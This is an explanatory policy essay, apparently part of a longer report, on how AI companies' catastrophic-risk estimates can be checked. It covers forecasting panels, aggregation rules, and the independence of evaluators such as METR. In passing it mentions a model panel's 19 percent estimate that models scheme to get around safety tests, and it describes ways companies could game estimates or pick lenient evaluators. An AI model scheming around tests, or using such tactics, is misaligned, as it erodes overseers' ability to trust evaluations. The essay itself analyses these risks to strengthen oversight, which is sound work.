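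The strictest rule would let late changes raise the estimate but not lower it. Any change that lowers it would have to wait for the next model, unless the company had improved its safeguards and repeated the registered test. This rule would have blocked three of the four changes in the invented example. It would still have allowed the estimate to rise in response to unexpected bad news, such as Anthropic's discovery about its contractors' missing filters.

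A one-way rule makes estimates too high on average. Suppose a model's true risk is 1 in 20,000, and a team starts with that figure and then finds four honest corrections. Two double the estimate and two halve it, so they cancel out. If only the increases count, the estimate rises to 1 in 5,000, and the company can't launch a model that is well within its limit.

An exception for blind corrections would reduce this problem. Someone who hasn't seen the results would decide whether the scoring code contains an error, and the team would recalculate the score only after that decision. The correction would stand whichever way it moved the estimate. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they revised their success criteria before learning who had used AI. This wouldn't work if anyone could tell from the error which way correcting it would move the score.

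Anthropic's policy requires the company to report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differ from what a risk report described. The company could extend this requirement to its tests and conversion rules. But a one-way rule would give a team a stronger reason to register low factors at the start, because it couldn't lower them later. Reviewers would therefore need to see the plan before testing begins, and should look hardest at the factors that no test will measure, such as the chance that a group tries at all.

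## Separate estimates and how to combine them

When no test can measure a factor, someone has to judge it. That judgment is more believable if it comes from several people who gain nothing from the launch and who settle on a figure before they see the company's. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain advances in AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar medians. The report they reviewed already contained its estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven separate estimates would have been.

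### Private estimates first

In the *Delphi method*, experts make estimates, learn what the others think and then revise. A version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) asks each expert to write down privately the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion of the reasons. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these with a formula. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020), which used IDEA, kept scores anonymous and did not seek a consensus, to prevent peer pressure from distorting anyone's judgment.

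*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the procedure on 76 people, who predicted 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish density and water temperature. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The combined estimates did better still, and six of the eight groups beat three-quarters of the individuals. On one question, the largest improvements came mostly from people discovering that they had misunderstood it. Discussion could likewise help people estimating AI risks notice when they have misunderstood terms such as "low" risk or "catastrophic" harm.

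Everyone in the study could join the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the questions a second time. The reef questions had answers that someone could measure within months. Nobody has shown that the procedure works as well for an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

The invented company could use IDEA as follows. It gives five outsiders its test results and a description of its safeguards, but not its own estimate of 1 in 16,000, which it deposits with the facilitator. The outsiders estimate, discuss and revise. Their final figures are 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 8,000. All of these are above the company's limit of 1 in 10,000, so all five outsiders would refuse the launch.

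### Starting from similar projects

Outsiders who work only from the company's plan may still adopt its optimism. In reference class forecasting, Flyvbjerg's remedy, the forecaster picks a class of past projects, works out how far their results differed from the original estimates, and decides where in that range the new project belongs.

The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) reports cost overruns for 355 rail projects. The median overrun was 19 percent, and 80 percent of projects overran by 60 percent or less. A planner with a basic estimate of £100 million would therefore budget £119 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £160 million for an 80 percent chance.

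Britain made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that the average overrun then fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. British projects also stayed within budget more often than planners had aimed for, while projects in the United States, which had not adopted the method, did so less often.

The comparison is imperfect because the government had discarded its older project records, so the 38 percent figure comes from a 2002 study for the Treasury and not from matched projects. Bigger budgets also reduce overruns even when costs stay the same. If projects still cost 38 percent more than the basic estimate, raising every budget by 31 percent cuts the average overrun to about 5 percent. The forecasts are then more accurate, but this isn't evidence that anyone became better at building railways. Park notes the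 opposite worry, that people tend to spend a reserve once they have it.

Planners can also work around the method. One who knows that officials will add 60 percent can submit an estimate of £75 million instead of £100 million and end up with a budget of £120 million. Planners can also influence the result through their choice of reference class. For bridges and tunnels, the median overrun is 20 percent across 117 projects worldwide but 51 percent across the six British ones. There are good arguments for using either sample, and a planner who wants the bridge built will find the arguments for the worldwide one more persuasive.

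According to Park, Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where political pressure is the main cause of bad forecasts. But Kahneman thought it would reduce deliberate distortion too, provided an independent agency checked the figures. The British results tend to support Kahneman's view, though they can't show how much of the earlier distortion was deliberate.

Since 1972, a US Defense Department group outside the offices that run weapons programmes has prepared independent cost estimates for the largest ones. A 2009 law put this work under a Senate-confirmed director. Weapons programmes still went over budget, sometimes badly. Officials could fund a programme at its sponsor's lower figure, so the overruns don't prove that the independent estimates were poor. They also can't show whether the practice saved money, because there is no matched set of programmes without a second estimate.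 If an AI company commissioned outside estimates but based its launch decision on its own, it would be similarly hard to tell whether the outside estimates were poor or whether commissioning them helped.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Several panels have already estimated a risk much like the one in the running example. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They also said how their answer would change if AI reached various abilities or if governments and companies took precautions. These are the median answers of the experts:

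| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but companies protect their models against jailbreaks and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The panel estimated risk for the whole world, so a company has to work out its own share. Suppose the invented company's model would account for a tenth of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario. Without the precautions, AI adds 0.95 percentage points, and the company's share is about 1 in 1,050. With them, AI adds 0.1 points, and the company's share is 1 in 10,000, exactly its limit. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but the 1 in 1,050 figure is close to the team's original estimate of 1 in 1,000 and far from 1 in 16,000.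 The 1 in 10,000 figure also depends on a screening law that the company can't enact, so strong filters alone wouldn't justify it.

Most of the forecasters thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

They erred in the other direction on a question about novices in a laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues before they were known, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2 percent did. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40 percent. *Superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16 percent, though the groups were small.

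This second panel also put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.3 percent, although AI had by then passed the virology test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5 percent. This suggests that people may not revise their estimates as far as they say they will, although the two panels were different groups and answered slightly different questions. After learning the trial's results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

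Individual forecasters also disagreed widely, even though the medians matched. In the second panel's first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. A company could find a qualified person to support almost any figure in between. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers.

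The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent figures on catastrophe cover AI as a whole. They come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June in which experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The median was 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. Because the assumed pace of progress can change the estimate about twelvefold, a company should ask its outside forecasters what pace they assumed.

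### Estimating each step of an attack

A company can't tell from a total of 1 in 2,000 which of its assumptions an outsider rejects, but it can with a method from the research group SaferAI, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The modellers split an attack into steps and first estimate the risk without AI. Experts then estimate how likely an attacker using an AI model is to succeed at a given step, assuming that a particular task is the hardest the model can reliably do. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty. The modellers then use a new model's test score to choose which set of estimates applies, much like the registered conversion rule in the running example.

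The work is slow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack but used human experts for only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, twice, for this one scenario. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the risk without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

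For the other scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare them with human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. They also arrived at a lower total risk and disagreed with each other less. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. A company that could choose between the two panels would have reason to prefer the simulated one, because it gave a lower total risk and is much cheaper.

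The same method guards against a subtle way of combining estimates unfairly. Suppose four outsiders start from the original factors in the running example, and each halves a different one. All four then put the risk at 1 in 2,000. If the company combines the lowest value given for each factor, it gets 1 in 16,000, which none of them believes. Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time before combining the totals.

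### A panel of language models

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi study with a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each given a role such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, then received a summary of all the answers and estimated again. The process stopped when the answers were close together or after five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

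The team then applied the panel to a safety case about cyberattacks. The panel estimated the chance that each of eight *defeaters* was true. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence insufficient. The panel put the chance that evaluators bias their tests under pressure at 66 percent, the chance that developers have reasons not to shut a system down at 67 percent, and the chance that models scheme to get around the tests at 19 percent.

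When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the answers varied by only a few percentage points. They count this as an advantage, since others can reproduce the result. But 50 copies of one model share its training and could share the same errors, so their answers can be consistent and still wrong. Seven of the eight answers fell between 62 and 73 percent, so the panel may not have distinguished much between the defeaters. It also avoided extreme probabilities on the Metaculus questions, which helped its score there but would be a serious fault when the right answer might be 1 in 10,000.

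Newer models forecast much better than GPT-4o-mini, and a simulated panel is a cheap way to see which parts of an argument look weak. It is less suitable for producing the estimate used to decide on a launch, because whoever writes the prompts can rerun the panel in private until it gives a convenient answer, and the company may have built the model making the estimates.

### Five estimates and one decision

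The invented company now has five outside figures to combine. The *median*, the middle one, is 1 in 2,000. The *geometric mean* multiplies the five probabilities and takes the fifth root:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{500} \times \tfrac{1}{1{,}000} \times \tfrac{1}{2{,}000} \times \tfrac{1}{4{,}000} \times \tfrac{1}{8{,}000}\right)^{1/5} = \tfrac{1}{2{,}000}$$

The two agree because each figure is half the one before. The ordinary average is higher, about 1 in 1,290, because the largest probabilities dominate it. There is a good reason to use it, since the average is the actual chance of a catastrophe if exactly one of the five outsiders is right and each is equally likely to be that one. A more cautious company could use the upper quartile, the level that a quarter of the estimates reach or exceed. With five estimates, that is the second highest, 1 in 1,000.

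*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many rules for combining estimates on real forecasts. Most performed about equally well, and most did slightly better than the plain average or the median. Many of the better rules gave more weight to some people, such as those who changed their minds or explained their reasoning. A company would have to fix these weights in advance, because otherwise it could use them to favour whoever it agreed with.

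The rules differ so little in ordinary accuracy that it makes sense to choose the one that is hardest to manipulate. The table shows what a single dishonest outsider could do.

| Rule | Honest panel | The highest estimate becomes 1 in 10 million | The lowest estimate becomes 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 1,290 | 1 in 2,670 | 1 in 48 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 14,500 | 1 in 525 |
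| Median | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most cautious quartile | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |

If the five outsiders' estimates are combined with a geometric mean, one absurdly low figure is enough to get the launch approved, even when the other four are all above the limit. A very low figure has much less effect on the arithmetic mean, but one very high figure can raise it to almost any level. The median and the quartile barely change with how extreme a single estimate is.

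A company can game the median by packing the panel. If it adds six people who all say 1 in 16,000, that becomes the median of the eleven estimates, and the launch passes. The most cautious quartile would still be about 1 in 2,700. So the quartile is the hardest of these rules to game, but it will also block some safe launches, and it gives the company more reason to keep worried people off the panel.

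Another kind of rule leaves the decision with the company but requires it to publish its reasons whenever its own estimate is, say, more than three times lower than the outsiders' median. The gap in the example is eightfold. To avoid explaining it, the company would have to raise its estimate to at least 1 in 6,000, which is over its limit, so it can't launch without giving its reasons. If the rule allowed a fivefold gap, the company could state exactly 1 in 10,000 and launch without explaining anything. The company should therefore fix the permitted gap before anyone makes an estimate.

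The obvious way to game this rule is to give a vague explanation, such as that the outsiders didn't understand the safeguards. Asking for reasons for each factor makes that harder. The middle outsider's estimate of 1 in 2,000 matches the original four factors with the new filter included. The rest of the gap comes from the team halving the other three factors, and the company would have to defend each of those changes to people who saw the same evidence and didn't make them.

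Company staff might also persuade the outsiders to lower their risk estimates during the discussion. The facilitator can publish the first-round estimates beside the final ones, so that readers can ask which argument changed people's minds. Publishing every estimate also lets readers who distrust the company's rule for combining them apply their own.

### Inside knowledge and shared mistakes

Companies can fairly object that outsiders may know as little about the model as some of the Nimrod's consultants knew about the aircraft, but companies can address this by giving outsiders access. For its pilot assessment of four companies in early 2026, METR received access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

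Expertise in a subject is also a poor guide to who will estimate well. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted accuracy well, and the virologists did worst at predicting the laboratory trial. But knowing particular facts about the system does matter, because an outsider who hasn't heard that a filter is switched off can't allow for it.

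A company can measure how much its inside knowledge matters by having outsiders estimate the risk twice, first from public information and then with the confidential evidence as well. If their median falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 12,000, the company knew something important. If it hardly moves, the company's lower figure must rest on something other than the evidence it shared.

Another objection is that no reference class fits, because nobody has released a model like this one before. The British guidance asks for 20 to 30 similar projects, and there aren't 20 AI catastrophes to study. There may be a usable class for a single factor, though. Suppose that in 4 of 24 earlier releases the company's filters turned out to have a fault that let everyone through. The new filter has tested well, and the team puts a group's chance of getting past it at 0.1. Allowing for the record gives

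$$\tfrac{4}{24} \times 1 + \tfrac{20}{24} \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

which raises the company's whole estimate from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 6,400, above the limit. The company could reply that it has since fixed the cause of those faults. That may be true, but the people who ran the four faulty filters presumably also thought that they were working.

Shared mistakes are the hardest problem, because combining estimates only cancels errors that differ. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel's average is worth only as much as that of

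$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasters are worth 1.7 independent ones, and fifty are worth only 2.0. The biological forecasts suggest that the correlation can be high, since most of the first panel underestimated how soon AI would pass the virology test and most of the second overestimated how much it would help novices. A company that already has five outsiders from the same few research institutes would gain more from one person with a different source of information, such as a police officer who has investigated attempted attacks, than from another forty-five who read the same papers.

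## What makes an outside estimator independent

The five outsiders in the invented example gained nothing from the launch, but real outside estimators are often less independent. The company may select them, pay them, decide what they can see and publish, and drop them if it dislikes the results. Any of these powers can give an outsider a reason to favor the company, and an outsider may be free of some but not others. METR, for instance, takes no payment from AI companies but can't see their internal data without their permission.

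### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that such terms matter comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a new system over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

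Under the new system, auditors were assigned to plants at random. They received a fixed fee from a common pool, and the fee was high enough to cover real measurements. Other technical staff then visited a random sample of plants and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to these spot checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

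Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. The terms of the work therefore changed how these firms behaved, and the improvement can't have come only from the new system attracting more honest firms.

The researchers changed selection, pay and checking together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The spot checks may have mattered a lot. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten readings and someone rechecks one reading in five at random. The chance that all ten escape is

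$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

so the auditor has about an 89 percent chance of getting caught at least once. Nobody can recheck a risk estimate as directly as smoke from a chimney, but a second team could rerun a random sample of the tests behind it, or check whether a filter was running on the days when the company said it was.

### Experts and rating agencies

An auditor who reports an illegal reading as legal probably knows what he is doing. Daniel Murrie and colleagues showed in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) that the hiring side also matters when experts are trying to score a case properly. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. Some were led to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the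 offenders as more dangerous.

The largest difference between prosecution and defence experts' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected without bias. The effect was smaller on a scoring method that left less room for judgment, which is another reason to fix in advance how test results become factors in a risk estimate. The bias could be worse in real trials, since lawyers also choose which expert to hire.

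Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, provide evidence on whether it matters who pays an estimator. Moody's and Standard & Poor's used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was mainly in bonds that were expected to bring the agency larger fees or had lower credit quality, which a general change in its methods wouldn't easily explain.

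Rating agencies have long argued that their business depends on their reputation for accuracy. But an agency can also lose a customer to a more generous competitor. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting defaults. If the agencies had learned more about the borrowers, their predictions should have improved. Something else may have changed in the same industries at the same time, but the result is a reason not to assume that more AI evaluators would mean stricter evaluations.

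Dropping strict evaluators can bias the results even if no evaluator ever tries to please the company. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and approve 20 percent of models, while the other half are lenient and approve 80 percent. A company that picks one at random each time gets approval half the time. Now suppose it keeps an evaluator who approves and replaces one who doesn't with another random pick. In the long run lenient evaluators do 80 percent of the work, and the approval rate is

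$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

or 68 percent. Every evaluator in this example gives an honest opinion.

### How Anthropic selects and pays reviewers

Anthropic's scaling policy requires the company to consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust when it selects external reviewers. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. The company also looks for reviewers with reasons to be candid, and its example of whom to avoid is a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with it.

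The Trust's approval is a useful check, though Anthropic still proposes the candidates. The word "entirely" is weak, since a firm that gets half its revenue from AI companies would still have a strong reason to please them. The policy also has no rule about who pays the reviewers or when Anthropic can replace them.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so an alarming report could hurt that business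 even if Anthropic took it well.

Anthropic has admitted that the funding arrangement isn't ideal, but that doesn't change Accenture's incentives. Every large AI company could instead pay into a shared fund according to its size, and an outside body could pick an evaluator for each assessment at random from an approved list. This would be close to the system tested in Gujarat. The main difficulty is that few organisations can do the work, but even with only two on the list, random selection would stop a company from picking the one it expected to be lenient.

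### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic's terms for METR's reviews varied a lot in 2026. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment rating using only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without changing any conclusions.

A company that publishes a review as critical as this one doesn't veto everything it dislikes, but readers can't count the reviews it has suppressed. A veto does the most harm when nobody outside the company knows that a review is under way. Companies could announce each review when it begins, so that outsiders could notice if the report never appeared.

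METR had much better access for the review and the companion assessment it published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements.

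For this work, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

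| Term | Gujarat, new system | METR's October review | METR's November work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by | Random draw | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Paid by | Common pool | Not AI companies | Not AI companies, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| Access | Direct measurements at the plant | Internal risk report only | Private report, internal data and interviews |
| Publication | Report goes to the regulator | Anthropic could veto or redact | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
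| Company can drop the outsider | No | Nothing in Anthropic's policy prevents it | Nothing in Anthropic's policy prevents it |

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same, which should also concern people who worry that AI is moving too fast. But the company also benefits commercially from secrecy, and METR can't show readers the evidence they would need to judge whether each redaction was necessary. When METR assessed four companies earlier in the year, it reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. So heavy redaction isn't inevitable in this kind of work, although the November topic was probably more sensitive.

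In September, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can tell a competent, tough evaluator from an overly friendly one only if evaluators publish their evidence and methods. If they publish just a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice. The November assessment partly met this standard. Readers could see how METR analysed the benchmark scores and how much its answer changed under other assumptions, but they had to trust its judgment about most of the best evidence.

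On October 15, five days before METR published its review of the misalignment rating, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on their review before the announcement and didn't have that access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. That is an improvement on the October review. A veto lets a company suppress an unfavourable conclusion, whereas redaction hides only the reasons for it. Anthropic's policy for formal external reviews goes a little further. Reviewers must keep confidential information to themselves but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about their treatment by Anthropic, and they must say whether they think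 the redactions were reasonable.

Reviewers with good access can still see the risk report too late to influence the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board sees the report, but the executives could still have made up their minds before the review is done. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions.

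### How close METR is to the companies

METR is the outside evaluator whose judgments matter most in this field, and its closeness to the companies has drawn criticism. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes flatly that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants follow much stricter rules on personal relationships, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed them. Anthropic's rules on such relationships cover family, partners and housemates but not friends.

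The other complaint is about METR's funding. METR hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, or donations made at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses a significant amount of free *tokens* from AI companies, the units in which they charge for the use of their models. Gyges calls these a payment in kind, worth millions of dollars, while accepting that METR would never resell them. For the November assessment, METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. Readers could better judge how much METR depends on each company if it published the retail value of that company's tokens beside its own budget.

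Gyges also traces METR's funding through donors. Coefficient Giving, a large foundation, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The foundation funded the organisation from which METR split off, as well as a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits to having no proof. Such an indirect connection is weak evidence about any particular review, but readers should know about it, as they would want to know who funds a study of a new drug.

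METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. It has twice publicly found Anthropic's arguments inadequate and has said that the company had plausibly already crossed a threshold it denied crossing. However, METR also agreed each time that the overall risk was low or very low. An honest evaluator would agree if the company were right, but so would an evaluator who felt free to criticise everything except the conclusion. METR hasn't yet faced the harder test of telling a company that the risk is too high when the company wants to launch a model.

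The ties also arise from hiring. METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, explained that assessing safety arguments requires people who follow the latest research, and that METR competes with AI companies to hire them. People who could work at either place will know each other, and some will move between them. During the November assessment, one team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. That was the right response, but the episode shows that evaluators can have a personal interest in a company's goodwill even when their employer takes no money from it.

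Gyges' point about staffing is harder to answer. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. A team that small has to rely on Anthropic's employees to point out what matters.

Embedding evaluators should help with that, but it brings them even closer to the people they are assessing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that those supervisors work for a government with legal powers, whereas Anthropic can tell METR to leave. A company could keep some distance by letting the embedded team gather the evidence and asking people who have never worked there to estimate the risk from it.

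### Dropped questions and dismissed employees

A company can avoid an awkward finding by dropping part of an assessment while keeping the evaluator. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR hadn't reached any conclusion, so Anthropic can't have been reacting to a finding, although it presumably knew roughly what the figures would show. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed the change and acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even a completely honest evaluator in this position has a reason to choose milder words.

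Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

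The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought the evaluation required, and the company may have enforced a legitimate rule in a way that frightened others. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the rule and the messages. Whoever is right, an employee who has noticed a flaw in a test and isn't sure whether mentioning it to METR could get them fired may well keep quiet, leaving the evaluator unaware of the flaw.

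A company could prevent much of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, which topics employees can discuss with the evaluator and through which channel. It could promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits, and send borderline cases to someone outside the launch team. Anthropic's policy already promises protection from retaliation to employees who report breaches of the policy, and rules out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Neither promise covers what employees can tell an evaluator during routine work.

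### What the law and the White House accord require

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach, relying on published frameworks and incident reports instead of compulsory audits.

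The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and many of these developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that spells out how to comply. Under the code, signatories bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar enough to another already known to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could cover many cases while qualified evaluators are scarce, and it relies on the developer's own search.

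Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A developer can't choose or dismiss these experts, or veto their findings. On paper, this arrangement meets more of the five terms than any that a company has offered voluntarily, but it will matter only if the Commission uses the power often enough for companies to expect an evaluation.

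In the United States, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on September 29, 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those auditors should expect to find. A deadline of a few weeks also favours firms that the companies already know.

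### Proposals for auditing

The most detailed proposals for changing these terms are in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). The paper notes that outside assessors usually work under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Several of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they know the problems at first hand but could also benefit from more auditing.

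Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor who accepts weaker terms. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the company. Each auditor should be able to choose its own measures instead of checking only the ones the company prefers.

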